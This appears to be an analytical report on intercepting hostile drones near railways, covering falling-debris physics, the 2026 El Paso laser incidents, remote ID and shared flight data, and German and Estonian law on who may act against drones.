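| Iron Drone | It descends under a parachute | Not stated; the interceptor flies at 180 km/h | The company's account of trials | Receives live video |
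| NoctuaNet2 | A net entangles it for recovery | Contest limit of 25 kg and 200 km/h | A jury passed it to the next stage | None during the interception |
| DLR's test | It falls, probably with the interceptor | Not stated | One reported success | Not stated |

None of these nets could hold a Shahed-type drone. They suit camera drones and perhaps slower FPV drones. The Israeli company ParaZero says its net stopped an FPV drone at 113 km/h, but Spider's Web's *Nie tylko zestrzelą drona. Teraz będą też łapać go w sieć* (2026) points out that the company ran the test itself. An American firm has ordered ParaZero's nets for an interceptor that already rams drones, so that its operators can choose the method that suits the location.

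### How hard a falling drone hits

Ignoring air resistance, a falling object's speed depends only on the height of the fall, and its energy on height and mass:

speed = √(2 × g × height)

energy = mass × g × height

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A 1 kg drone that falls 50 metres hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, with 490 joules of kinetic energy.

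For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since 2021 barred certain drones from flying over people if they could cause more injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. The limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) for drones that keep away from open-air crowds. The falling drone has 14 times the energy of the higher limit, and it would have reached the lower one after falling 1.5 metres.

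Air resistance slows a falling drone, but not enough to make the impact safe. Suppose the drone has a drag coefficient of 1 and a frontal area of 0.03 square metres. Its speed would never exceed 23 metres per second, but from 50 metres it would land at about 21 metres per second with 227 joules of energy. A drone's plastic arms bend on impact, so a person would absorb only part of that energy, but 15% would be enough to reach the higher limit.

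A parachute can bring the energy down to 34 joules if the drone is light. A 1 kg drone may then land at 8.2 metres per second, and a parachute 45 cm across is enough, assuming a typical drag coefficient of 1.5. A heavier drone has to land more slowly, and the parachute must also hold up more weight. Together these effects make the necessary diameter proportional to the mass:

diameter in metres = 0.45 × mass in kg

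A 10 kg drone needs a parachute 4.5 metres across, and a 25 kg drone needs one 11 metres across. Even the smaller one would be awkward to fit on a 4 kg interceptor.

A captured drone drifts further in the wind if it descends more slowly. From 50 metres, in a wind of 8 metres per second, the 1 kg drone drifts 49 metres and the 10 kg drone about 150 metres. A parachute softens the landing but makes its location more dependent on the wind, which is a poor trade-off beside an overhead line.

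### How many people it would hit

A rough estimate multiplies the number of people per square metre by the casualty area, the patch of ground on which the falling object would strike anyone standing there:

people hit = casualty area × people per square metre

A compact drone falling straight down might have a casualty area of less than 1 square metre. We assume 5 square metres here to allow for a larger drone that comes in at an angle or breaks up. In a district with 4,000 people per square kilometre, uncontrolled falls would then hit an average of one person in every 50 falls. On a platform with one person per square metre, a single fall would hit an average of five people.

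The table also includes two other cases. In a collision, both aircraft fall, and the interceptor may be the heavier of the two. The last column is for a net interceptor that drops 5% of its catches, which is an invented figure.

| Place | One aircraft falls | Two aircraft fall | Net that drops 5% of catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, 10 people per km² | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 |
| Town, 4,000 people per km² | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
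| Platform, 1 person per m² | 5 | 10 | 0.25 |

These figures count people hit, not killed, and ignore roofs, which protect most people in the town and some on the platform. Even so, where a drone is intercepted matters more than how. Ramming it over the town would hit about a sixth as many people on average as netting it over the platform. A railway that uses the gentlest interceptor available above waiting passengers may be worse off than one that rams drones over the fields outside the station.

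Weapons that miss their target also fall to the ground. On the night of 9 September 2025, Polish and allied aircraft fired at Russian drones that had crossed into Poland, and an object tore open the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that it was a missile from a Polish F-16, and that the missile's guidance had failed and it had not exploded. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister responsible for the security services, then said that everything pointed to a missile fired by a Polish aircraft in the country's defence. Nobody was hurt. A stray net is much less dangerous to people, since WinFly's entire net gun weighs 210 grams, but even a light net can cause trouble on an electrified line.

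### Debris on the rails and in the wires

Wreckage that touches both the overhead line and something earthed causes a short circuit, which shuts off power to that section. A net or parachute could hang from the line without causing a short circuit, at least while it is dry. The next train might then catch it with its pantograph, the arm on the roof that collects current, and pull down the wire. Trains have to wait while staff switch off the power, earth the wire and then remove the object.

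A broken wire also makes evacuation dangerous, because it may still be live when passengers climb down beside it. An interception directly above a halted electric train could therefore trap its passengers on board. If more drones are on the way, it is much safer to stop the first one a few hundred metres to the side of the train.

Objects on the rails are most dangerous in the minutes before anyone reports them. Suppose trains run every four minutes at 160 km/h, about 10.7 km apart, and each needs 2,107 metres to stop, the distance the European Railway Agency calculated for a three-coach train. If debris lands at a random moment, the next train has a 20% chance of being too close to stop in time if its driver is warned instantly, and a 45% chance if the warning takes a minute.

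A train would probably knock a 1 kg camera drone aside with little damage. A 25 kg interceptor with a large battery could do more damage, since a train at 160 km/h would hit it with about 25 kilojoules of energy. It makes sense to tell the signaller before the interceptor fires. The signaller can then hold the next train at a station until a camera shows that the rails and the wire are clear. The interceptor could film them on its way back. Holding a train for a few minutes is so minor compared with a collision that software could request it automatically whenever an interceptor takes off towards the line.

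### A charge that survives capture

An armed drone can still explode when it is caught. A contact fuse might go off when the net hits or when the drone touches the ground, and a pilot who still has a radio link could set off the charge. Tagesschau presents the A1-Falke's ability to carry drones away as an answer to explosives, but the target in its report represented a spy drone. Armed drones are no longer only a wartime problem. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *„Keine Insel der Seligen mehr“*, a drone carrying explosives caused alarm at Leipzig airport in August.

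The interceptor therefore needs a route and a landing place where an explosion would hurt nobody. A small drone's charge is far smaller than a Shahed-type drone's, but even half the 200-metre distance that Ukrainian Railways recommends to evacuated passengers would require an empty circle of about 3 hectares, or roughly four football pitches. Few city stations have that much empty ground nearby, and the interceptor might have to carry the charge over streets and houses to reach it.

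The best method for stopping an armed drone depends on where it is. Over open country, ramming may be safer than netting, because a mid-air explosion there does little harm and no bomb-disposal team has to approach an intact device. Close to a crowd, it is probably better to carry the netted drone away than to let it fall, since a charge that survived the net might still go off when it hits the platform. A parachute is the least attractive choice because it delivers the charge intact to a place nobody has chosen.

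Würzburg University's net interceptor works by itself after someone presses a start button and sets the captured drone down at a predefined place, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Capturing Rogue Drones* (2025). Its developers wanted to preserve the drone as evidence. That place may be unsuitable for an armed drone, so the system needs at least two landing sites, one convenient for the police and one far from people.

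### Choosing where to intercept

Like an interceptor that cuts its motors, a disabled target keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance:

distance = speed × √(2 × height / g)

Once disabled, a camera drone flying at 20 metres per second and a height of 50 metres lands 64 metres further on. A propeller Shahed-type drone flying at 51 metres per second and a height of 500 metres lands 515 metres further on. In the earlier example, the interceptor that waited for human approval before launching met the drone 360 metres from the railway. The interception would have succeeded, but the heavier pieces, which air resistance slows least, could have landed on the line or beyond it. Launching on the first alarm moved the meeting point out to 650 metres, so the wreckage would have fallen short of the line. Intercepting at 360 metres is still far better than not intercepting if the drone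 is diving at a train, but if it is flying past to a power station, the falling wreckage could endanger a railway that was not under attack.

A net interception that began safely outside a station could end above the platforms, because the interceptor may have to chase the drone from behind. Nets work best when the target is hardly moving relative to the interceptor. A drone that crosses in front of a 4-metre net at 100 km/h moves from the net's centre to its edge in 0.07 seconds. Chasing from behind avoids this but covers a lot of ground. The research version of the A1-Falke could fly at 120 km/h. If it started 300 metres behind a drone flying at 100 km/h, it would need 54 seconds to catch up, and the drone would fly 1.5 km in that time.

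It can then be safer to let the drone pass. Let D be the number of people the fall would hit and H the number an attack would injure. If the interceptor misses, nothing changes, so its success rate drops out of the comparison. Intercepting the drone here is better than leaving it alone if:

chance of an attack > D / H

Suppose that an attack on a full platform would injure 50 people. Using the illustrative figures above, ramming the drone over the platform would hit 10, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. For the net that drops 5% of its catches, the threshold is 0.5%. Over farmland, almost any suspicion justifies either method if we consider only the risk to people below.

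A chance above 20% is hard to reach in peacetime. In the earlier one-in-10,000 example, only about half the alarms were real even with two independent sensors, and a hostile pilot may only want to take pictures. A drone that dives at the passengers could exceed that chance. If a drone is just flying over, the wait is short, because at 20 metres per second it crosses a 200-metre platform in 10 seconds. An interceptor that can follow its target, as Argus says the A1-Falke can, could stay behind the drone and fire over the fields on the far side.

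If a drone hovers over the platform instead of passing, staff can clear the area under it. This reduces D, so an interception that would have been reckless five minutes earlier becomes reasonable. Clearing the area takes an announcement and some people to direct the crowd, and it works with every design of interceptor.

A railway would have to map in advance where a netted or rammed drone can be allowed to fall, and where an interceptor can carry an armed one, because there is no time to work this out during an interception. Software could then predict the landing area continuously from the drone's height and speed and the wind, and block the net while that area includes a platform or a line with a train approaching. Automating this is reasonable because an unnecessary block usually delays the shot by only a few seconds. That delay matters if a drone is already diving at people, so the operator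 needs a way to override the block.

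## When defenders hit the wrong target

Intercepting a drone in a safe place is still a mistake if the drone is harmless. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a counter-drone laser at what was probably a party balloon. About two weeks later, soldiers used the same type of laser to shoot down a CBP drone. Railways could easily make the second mistake, because they fly drones themselves.

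### A balloon near El Paso

The laser, called LOCUST, belonged to the US Army. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved lending it to CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, according to *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*, a Washington Post report published in the Daily Herald. Soldiers trained the CBP staff who fired it but were not authorised to shoot down drones in the area, sources told DefenseScoop (2026).

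Accounts of the target conflict. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an incursion by a Mexican cartel drone and said the threat had been neutralised. An unnamed US official said CBP had shot down a suspected drone that now appeared to be a balloon made of Mylar, a shiny plastic film, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Two officials told the Washington Post much the same. A congressional aide told Reuters that CBP had reportedly used the laser against four suspected cartel drones, but the Associated Press reported that it hit nothing.

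A balloon is the most likely explanation, since officials gave that explanation to several news organisations even though it embarrassed their government. It is unclear how many targets and hits there were, what the officers saw on their screen, or how long they watched before firing.

Watching for longer might have helped. A balloon drifts with the wind, so software can test for one by subtracting the wind from the object's movement:

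velocity through the air = velocity over the ground − wind velocity

An object moving north at 5 metres per second in a wind blowing north at the same speed is not moving through the air. A drone hovering in that wind has to fly at 5 metres per second through the air to stay in place. A drone could briefly match the wind by chance, and the wind at its height may differ from the forecast, but an object drifting with the wind for a few minutes would be a good reason not to fire.

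There was probably time for this check. According to a Homeland Security assessment that airport staff received that night, the FAA believed drones from Mexico had been used only for surveillance or smuggling, and knew of no armed ones. NOTUS's *'Mass Confusion'* published the assessment and the staff's messages.

### An airport closed without explanation

The FAA, which is responsible for civilian flight safety, had warned that nobody had yet deemed the laser safe to use near civilian aircraft, according to the Reuters report in Arab News, *US military shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* (2026). The agency had planned to review the risks with the Pentagon, but defence officials wanted to move faster.

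Reports differ on how much the FAA knew. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* cites a CBS News report that the FAA knew of a ten-day period in which CBP would use the laser, and a New York Times report that CBP fired without telling the FAA. Both could be true if the FAA knew the period but not the time of each shot, which air traffic controllers would need to keep aircraft clear.

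On the evening of 10 February, the FAA banned all flights for ten days within 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) of El Paso's airport, up to about 18,000 feet. It did not consult the White House or the Pentagon. The local FAA manager could tell the airport only that the reason was "security". One airport security manager waited to see whether the notice was a mistake, and staff called in extra police without knowing what they were preparing for.

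The ban took effect at 11:30 pm and ended at 7 am, after the White House intervened. During the ban, medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles (72 km) away. DroneXL (2026) reports that 14 flights were cancelled and that a plane carrying surgical equipment from Dallas never arrived. The disruption would have been far greater if the ban had lasted its full ten days, for which airlines had scheduled more than 1,000 flights.

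The closure caused nearly all of this harm, although it may have been a reasonable response to a laser whose safety was unknown. Duffy later said the closure was not a mistake and that he did not think poor communication had caused the problem. But Reuters reported that the FAA lifted the ban in return for a Pentagon promise to delay further tests until a safety review. The two agencies could presumably have agreed on that before the closure.

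Officials also disagreed about what the law required. Senior Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson told senators that the military had to "coordinate" with the FAA but did not need its approval. Senator Maria Cantwell (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that using the laser without adequate coordination had probably broken the law. A railway could have the same dispute with police or soldiers guarding a station. Their agreement should state whether the police or soldiers only have to inform the railway's control room before firing, or the control room can refuse.

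### A friendly drone at Fort Hancock

The second incident happened near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles (80 km) southeast of El Paso. CBP was flying a small drone in what the agencies later described as military airspace. CBP had not told the Pentagon about the flight, according to a Pentagon official's initial assessment. Soldiers took the drone for a threat and shot it down with a LOCUST laser.

*Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) dates the shot to Thursday 26 February. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026), Reuters and CBS News date it to Wednesday. Wednesday is more likely. The FAA restricted flights in the area on Thursday evening, when the incident became public.

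The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA confirmed the engagement in a joint statement, which called the drone "seemingly threatening" but did not say who was at fault. Cantwell's letter states that CBP failed to notify the military of its flight, and that leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies at a classified briefing on 4 March. Criticism came from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Cruz told DefenseScoop after the briefing that coordination "fell far below what should have happened".

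The direct loss was one small drone. The FAA's restriction was due to last until 24 June and did not affect commercial flights, though air ambulances needed permission to enter. Poor coordination can do far more harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA and the Army had not shared data on close calls near Washington's Reagan National Airport before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in 2025, killing 67 people.

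The soldiers at Fort Hancock were right that the object was a drone, and they had reason to expect a hostile one. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. A sharper camera might have shown the drone's model, but not whose it was, because a government agency and a smuggler can buy the same model.

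A message from CBP would probably have prevented the mistake, and a call from the soldiers, who work closely with CBP, might have too. As with two sensors, having both checks is much safer than having one, unless a single problem, such as a broken phone line or an understaffed office, can stop both.

### What the agencies fixed

The FAA observed demonstrations of the laser in March and announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon on 10 April. The FAA (2026) concluded that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. That finding addresses the dispute that closed El Paso's airport, but the laser could still shoot down the wrong drone.

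The military then used the laser much more, bringing down 11 drones in the ten days from 25 August, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Officials said they now coordinated regularly with the FAA. They also reported about 75% fewer drones in the Rio Grande Valley, but acknowledged that smugglers might have changed their routes.

Including the one at Fort Hancock, the total is 12 drones, at least one of them friendly. The 11 later ones may all have been hostile. A fall in drone activity does not show that, but the wreckage could. In a test that CBS News watched, the laser damaged a propeller and the battery came out, but the drone was still identifiable. The Army could examine every drone it recovers and publish how many belonged to smugglers, agencies or hobbyists. A railway that brings down drones should do the same, because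 otherwise it may count drones it brought down by mistake as successes.

### The railway's own drones

Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, announced in June 2026 that it would test remotely operated drones at Romford, in east London, from late summer. The drones send live pictures to railway staff, and the pilot does not need to see them. According to Network Rail's *Drone trials at Romford to improve incident response across Anglia* (2026), the drones would help staff respond to trespassers and find damage with thermal cameras. A parallel trial was planned at Gloucester.

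The flights were to stay within 400 metres of Romford's control centre, but Network Rail wants to extend this to 4 km. That would increase the area where its drones might appear from about 0.5 to 50 square kilometres. Flights that respond to trespassers also can't be scheduled in advance. They begin when somebody reports an intruder, which is when a security team is most likely to suspect an unknown drone of being hostile.

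In September 2024 Deutsche Bahn announced much larger plans, for about 100 long-range drones across Germany, with tests to begin in spring 2025, according to tagesschau's *Bahn setzt Langstrecken-Drohnen ein*. Each drone would have a range of about 150 km and could fly at night, in bad weather and while trains were running. A team guarding a station could therefore encounter a drone that colleagues had launched from another region.

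If 100 drones each inspected 150 km of line a day, they would cover 15,000 km of a 34,000 km network, and one would pass an average point about 160 times a year. If 100 guarded sites each mistook inspection drones for hostile ones on 1% of passes and shot them down, they would destroy about 160 a year, more than the whole fleet. An error rate of 1% may sound good in a laboratory, but it is far too high for sites that inspection drones pass about every other day.

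Police, power companies and hobbyists also fly drones near railways. Their drones can look and sound exactly like a hostile one, so a defender needs information that radar and cameras can't provide.

### What a drone's broadcast proves

Many drones now broadcast an electronic identity, often called remote ID. About once a second, the drone sends a serial or registration number, its position, height and speed, and the position of its pilot or take-off point. The broadcast uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so people nearby can receive it on many phones. The United States and the European Union require many types of drone to broadcast remote ID, but not all. For example, US rules exempt recreational drones under 250 grams.

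A drone's identification broadcast is good evidence that the drone is harmless, because most people planning an attack would not want to reveal their location. It is not proof, because the messages usually carry no digital signature and a hostile pilot can copy a railway drone's identification number. Radar can expose a false position, but it cannot detect a copied number broadcast with the drone's true position.

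The absence of a broadcast is much weaker evidence. The drone may be too old or too light to need a transmitter, its transmitter may have failed, or it may be out of the receiver's range. Police may also turn off the broadcast during a surveillance flight because the people they are watching could read it.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 drones are hostile, that 90% of the harmless drones broadcast an identity, and that 10% of the hostile ones broadcast a false one. The receiver then picks up 891 harmless drones and one hostile drone, while 99 harmless drones and nine hostile ones broadcast nothing. The table shows how these numbers change with the share of hostile drones.

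| Hostile share of all drones | Hostile share of broadcasting drones | Hostile share of silent drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

In every row of the table, a silent drone is more likely to be hostile, but in peacetime most silent drones would still be harmless. The table also covers only drones. Birds and balloons never broadcast, so a rule that treated every silent object as hostile would have misidentified the balloon at El Paso.

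A defender's jamming can also block a friendly drone's Remote ID broadcast. Remote ID often uses the 2.4 GHz band, which many consumer drones also use for control and video, so a jammer that covers this band could block both the broadcast and the control link. The system should therefore record a drone's broadcast before jamming starts, and should not treat a loss of signal during jamming as a sign of hostility.

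### Flight plans and shared positions

Registration can mean recording a drone or its operator in a database, or declaring in advance where and when a drone will fly. A database record helps police find the owner but contains no information about a particular flight. At Fort Hancock, the owner's name would have helped only if the soldiers could have obtained it before they fired. If the flight had been declared, they would have known to expect the drone.

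A declared flight doesn't prove that the object on the radar is the drone in the plan. If Network Rail declares that it will inspect a junction between 10 am and noon, a hostile drone could arrive at 11. The inspection drone may also be late or off course. Its live position, sent by the operator, is much better evidence because the system can compare it with the sensor track.

A British trial called SOCNI tested this kind of sharing on a railway. NATS (2026), the UK's main air traffic control company, announced in June that the trial was complete. The software company DroneCloud led it, with NATS, Network Rail, Transport for Wales, British Transport Police and RUAS as partners. Several operators flew drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace. They all had access to the same information and followed agreed rules on whose flight took priority. The live demonstration used real aircraft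 in simulated situations.

The trial aimed to help cooperating operators fly safely together, not to find hostile drones, but a counter-drone system could use the same data. If CBP and the soldiers had shared such a display, the CBP drone should have appeared on it with its owner's name.

NATS has published no figures on how many drones took part or how often data arrived late. Delay limits how closely the system can require a reported position to match the radar. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 100 metres in five seconds, so if its shared position is five seconds old and the radar is accurate to 14 metres, the system has to accept a mismatch of up to 114 metres. A hostile drone flying that close to an inspection drone could be mistaken for a friendly one. With positions one second old, the limit falls to 34 metres, and the area in which this mistake could happen shrinks by about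 90%.

Shared data would help most with friendly drones that do not broadcast. In the example with ten hostile drones in 1,000, there were 99 silent harmless drones and nine silent hostile ones. If shared data accounted for 90% of the harmless ones, about ten would remain, and almost half of the unexplained drones would be hostile. But a hobbyist who ignores the broadcast rules probably doesn't share a position either. If the data accounted for only half of the silent harmless drones, 15% of the unexplained drones would be hostile. That would justify sending an officer to look for the pilot, but rarely shooting a drone down over a railway.

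Police may be reluctant to share the position of a secret flight with every power company and drone club. Instead, the counter-drone system could send the police the position of an unknown drone and receive only a yes or no on whether it is theirs. The exchange would need to be automatic, because a drone could reach the railway while staff were still finding the right person to call.

The system must also detect when its data are missing. If the connection to the shared service fails, the list of friendly drones may look empty even though several are in the air. The software should then warn the operator that friendly drones may be present and stop any automatic engagement, unless somebody has confirmed by other means that the airspace is clear.

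When the data do work, software can reasonably block an attack on a drone whose broadcast, shared position and radar position all agree. The operator should be able to override the block if the drone dives at a train, because a hostile pilot may have copied an authorised drone's identity. The software should never start an attack automatically just because it finds no match. It should point a camera at the drone, ask the other operators about it and keep watching for as long as the drone's distance and behaviour allow.

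## Germany and Estonia: who may act against a drone near a peacetime railway

In Germany, a police officer will normally decide whether to stop a drone over a railway, because Deutsche Bahn has no explicit legal power even to detect one. Parliament rewrote much of the law on drones in 2026, and the table shows who may do what under the revised law.

| Who | Where | Detection | Jamming or physical interception |
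|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Police | On and above federal railway premises | Yes | Yes, including weapons, if other measures would be futile or much harder |
| State police | Everywhere in their state, including railway premises | Yes, explicitly in at least four states | Yes, but the permitted means vary by state |
| Armed forces | Where a state asks for help | Yes, as technical support | Only to prevent a catastrophe, and only if nothing else would work |
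| Deutsche Bahn | Its own premises | No explicit power | No explicit power, though emergency rights may apply |

### Federal and state police

The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed a new Federal Police Act in July 2026, according to DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026). Its powers will apply only once the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, consents and the Act enters into force. Section 39, whose final wording appears in the Interior Committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), lets officers act against a drone, its controller or the link between them. The committee added the words "including weapons" to prevent disputes about what the section permits.

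Hesse gave its state police an explicit power against drones in December 2024, and Rhineland-Palatinate copied the wording two months later. Bavaria followed with the *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Drohnenüberflügen in Bayern* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2025), and Brandenburg with the *Gesetz zum Schutz vor unbemannten Fahrzeugsystemen* (Landtag Brandenburg, 2026). In states without such a law, the police rely on their general power to avert dangers. In *Kompetenzrechtliche Fragen der Schaffung von Befugnisnormen zur Verteidigung gegen Drohnen* (2025), Thiel and Probst favour specific rules but report that many lawyers consider the general power sufficient.

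Hesse's law mentions only "technical means", and one legal commentary concludes that the term does not cover weapons. A federal officer and a state officer on the same platform could therefore have different powers over the same drone.

In Germany, responsibility for acting against a drone depends mainly on where the drone is, according to *Neutralisierung privater und gewerblicher Drohnen durch den Staat* (2025), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the German parliament's research service. This works badly for railways because their land is narrow. A camera drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses a 20-metre-wide strip in one second. It is also usually safest to bring a drone down outside that strip, so that the wreckage misses the line. In the earlier example, the interceptor that launched on the first alarm met its target about 650 metres from the railway, where the state police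 are normally responsible.

The Federal Police could argue that the drone threatens the railway wherever it flies. The German government's draft of the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2025), requires the Federal Police to consult other authorities whose responsibilities they affect, or to inform them immediately afterwards if the danger is too urgent to consult them first. For a guarded station, the two forces should agree in advance who may intercept a drone and how far from the station.

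### When the armed forces may shoot

Germany's parliament amended the Aviation Security Act on 26 February 2026, passing the *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) without changing the government's text. The Bundesrat then approved it, according to Drones' *Federal government adopts measures to secure airspace*. Before the change, soldiers helping the police could force an aircraft away or fire warning shots, but could not shoot down a drone.

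The affected state must ask for help, and the Defence Ministry then decides. Under the explanatory notes in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the circumstances must also suggest an attack on people's lives or on critical infrastructure, and force must be the only way to avert it. The Constitutional Court requires the threat of an event of catastrophic proportions. The notes give the example of an attack on transport facilities that seriously disrupts the movement of casualties, medical supplies, food or troops. A drone carrying explosives toward a major freight bridge might qualify, but a camera drone over a branch line would not.

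The defence minister no longer has to consult the interior minister, and the ministry can delegate the decision. That saves time, but a request from a state to a ministry will still rarely take less than half a minute. The armed forces also keep units in reserve for this work only around some major events. They are therefore more useful to a railway for lending radars or protecting a site during a planned event than for responding to a surprise attack.

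The armed forces need no request from a federal state to stop a foreign military drone that enters German airspace, because doing so counts as national defence. But it is difficult to know who sent a drone. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) proposes that the armed forces protect military installations from reconnaissance drones and the state police protect civilian sites. The state police would then deal with a drone photographing a railway bridge, even if a foreign government had sent it.

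### No rule on automated engagement

Neither Section 39, the new drone section of the Federal Police Act, nor the amended Aviation Security Act mentions automated engagement. The police act does require human checks on automation elsewhere. If software matches a face in live station video to a wanted person, two officers trained in the risks of AI must check the match separately, or one officer if the danger is urgent. The police must also record the number of false matches. Section 39 requires no similar check before an interceptor fires a net above a platform.

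One reason for the difference is that acting on a face match can usually wait a minute, while acting against a drone may not. But the law's ordinary conditions still favour human approval, because someone has to judge whether there is a danger and whether a milder measure would work. Bavarian police law defines a danger as a situation that is sufficiently likely to cause harm if nobody intervenes. In the earlier example with one hostile drone among 10,000 objects, an alarm from a single sensor was right about 1% of the time. German courts accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, so such an alarm might justify clearing a platform, but it would be a weak basis for bringing the object down onto the platform.

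Officers might be able to make these judgements in advance for a defined zone and then supervise an automated system. It is unclear whether that would satisfy section 39. Pressure to try this approach will grow, because the German armed forces have already chosen the company Tytan to develop a system for some of their bases. According to Mint, one pilot can use Tytan's interceptors against up to eight drones at once. With a 30-second warning, a pilot facing eight drones would have less than four seconds to judge each one.

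### What Deutsche Bahn can do now

When parliament changed the Aviation Security Act, it also passed a resolution (2026) acknowledging that operators of critical infrastructure have no explicit legal basis for detecting or stopping drones, and that the limits of their property and emergency rights are not always clear. The Civil Code lets anyone damage another person's property if that property poses a danger and the damage is necessary and proportionate. A guard who knocked down a drone diving at passengers could probably rely on this rule, but it is a much weaker basis for a permanent system that engages drones every week.

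Jamming is even harder to justify, because using radio frequencies in Germany requires permission. The research service believes the police may be exempt, but a railway company has no obvious claim to that exemption.

Deutsche Bahn needs no new power to hold its own trains, clear a platform or call the police. Under the government's draft, which the committee left unchanged on this point, the company must tell the Federal Police directly about any event that endangers passengers or operations. Railway companies must also give the police their timetables and actual train movements, free of charge and in good time. An interceptor could use the same data to avoid passing trains, but only if it receives train positions in real time.

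Deutsche Bahn is also taking advice from Ukraine. In November 2026, Ukrainian Railways' chief executive, Pertsovskyi, described the talks, which cover sabotage as well as drone attacks (Knauth, 2026, *Ukraine spricht mit Deutscher Bahn über Drohnenabwehr*). He said Deutsche Bahn's security managers were studying possible threats in advance, but he gave no details. He expects the danger to trains in Germany to grow even without a major war, and pointed out how easily a drone could hit a high-speed train.

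Ukraine's methods for tracking drones and warning train drivers should transfer to peacetime railways better than its methods for shooting drones down, because the latter depend on wartime law and airspace without airliners.

### A birthday party beside Frankfurt Airport

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, has described a drone alarm at Frankfurt Airport that was set off by someone filming a child's birthday party next door. He said the airport would have stopped flights after such an alarm in the past, but staff now quickly find out what is happening first.

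That requires more than a better detector. Staff need to know where the drone is and preferably where its pilot is, and they need a camera or a patrol to check. Someone must also have the authority to keep traffic moving in the meantime, and a deadline to stop traffic if they still don't know.

Checking alarms before stopping traffic can greatly reduce delays. Suppose a site has 100 alarms a year and stops traffic for 30 minutes each time, for a total of 50 hours. If a three-minute check resolves 95 of them, the other five cause only 2.5 hours of stoppages. But traffic also keeps moving for those three minutes during a real attack. In that time, a camera drone at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 km, and a jet-powered Shahed-type drone at 600 km/h covers 30 km. Checking first is sensible when the drone is hovering over a garden or when nearly all drones are harmless, but not during a raid.

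Bilger gave no figures on how often the checks succeed. Airports cannot always keep flights running. Večernji list reports that dozens of flights were diverted over one weekend because of a suspected drone at Munich. Bilger has asked Germany's air traffic control company to buy more detection equipment for international airports. On a railway, a suspicious drone could also be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest specialist team.

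### Estonia's two-minute stops

Estonia has rehearsed stopping trains in response to a drone threat, which requires no weapon. On 10 June 2026, the track operator Eesti Raudtee and the passenger railway Elron did this on four lines in the east and south of the country, according to *Eesti Raudtee Tests Drone Threat Drill on Four Lines* (2026). The drill coincided with a test of the national alert system, which sounded sirens and sent text messages.

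When the alert came, dispatchers ordered every train on these lines to stop at the next station or halt. Train staff made announcements and acted out the start of an evacuation, but passengers stayed on board. Within two minutes, dispatchers told each driver by voice to continue.

Elron's safety officer, Madis Koll, was concerned about slow communication, wrong decisions to suspend traffic and staff unprepared for drones. The drill was a reasonable test of communication and gave the staff practice. It could not test whether dispatchers would make the right decision, because the organisers had decided in advance when and where the trains would stop. Nobody had to detect a drone, judge whether it threatened a particular train or deal with a false alarm.

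Two minutes is also far too short for a real evacuation. In Ukraine, getting everyone off a full train and 200 metres away takes about 11 minutes. If Estonian stations were 10 km apart, a train at 100 km/h would need an average of three more minutes to reach the next one. The total is about 14 minutes, in which a propeller drone at 180 km/h flies 42 km. Two of the tested lines end at Narva and Koidula, on the Russian border, so warning trains there that early would require Estonia to detect drones tens of kilometres inside Russia.

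Restarting trains may be a problem too. If each spoken order takes 30 seconds, one dispatcher can release only four trains in two minutes. The operators have not published how many trains took part, so it is hard to tell how severely the drill tested this. A more demanding exercise would give dispatchers unannounced alarms, some of them false, and evacuate at least one full train.

### Should operators have their own interceptors?

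Counter-drone companies want operators of airports, power stations and similar sites to have wider powers, Večernji list reports. They would sell more equipment as a result, but Parliament itself acknowledged that the security services can't always protect these sites everywhere, because the time to react is so short. Germany's critical infrastructure law barely deals with drones, according to Table.Media's *Kritis Umbrella Law* (2026). An operator who sees a drone coming may therefore have no clear right to stop it, even if the police are 20 minutes away.

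The Bundestag's resolution asks the government only to examine whether and how to authorise critical infrastructure operators to act against drones, and to draft a law if the review finds a need. Some reports make this position sound firmer. For example, Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026) describes members calling on the government to authorise operators to act.

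The opposing case starts from the principle that the use of force belongs to the state. German constitutional law requires parliament to settle the essential limits on measures that restrict basic rights, so it could not leave companies to write their own rules for attacking other people's drones. The more practical objection is air safety. Airspace is open to public traffic under federal supervision, and a security guard at a station may not know about a police drone or a rescue helicopter nearby. If hundreds of companies had interceptors, they would endanger one another's aircraft. Parliament also wants the review to consider liability.

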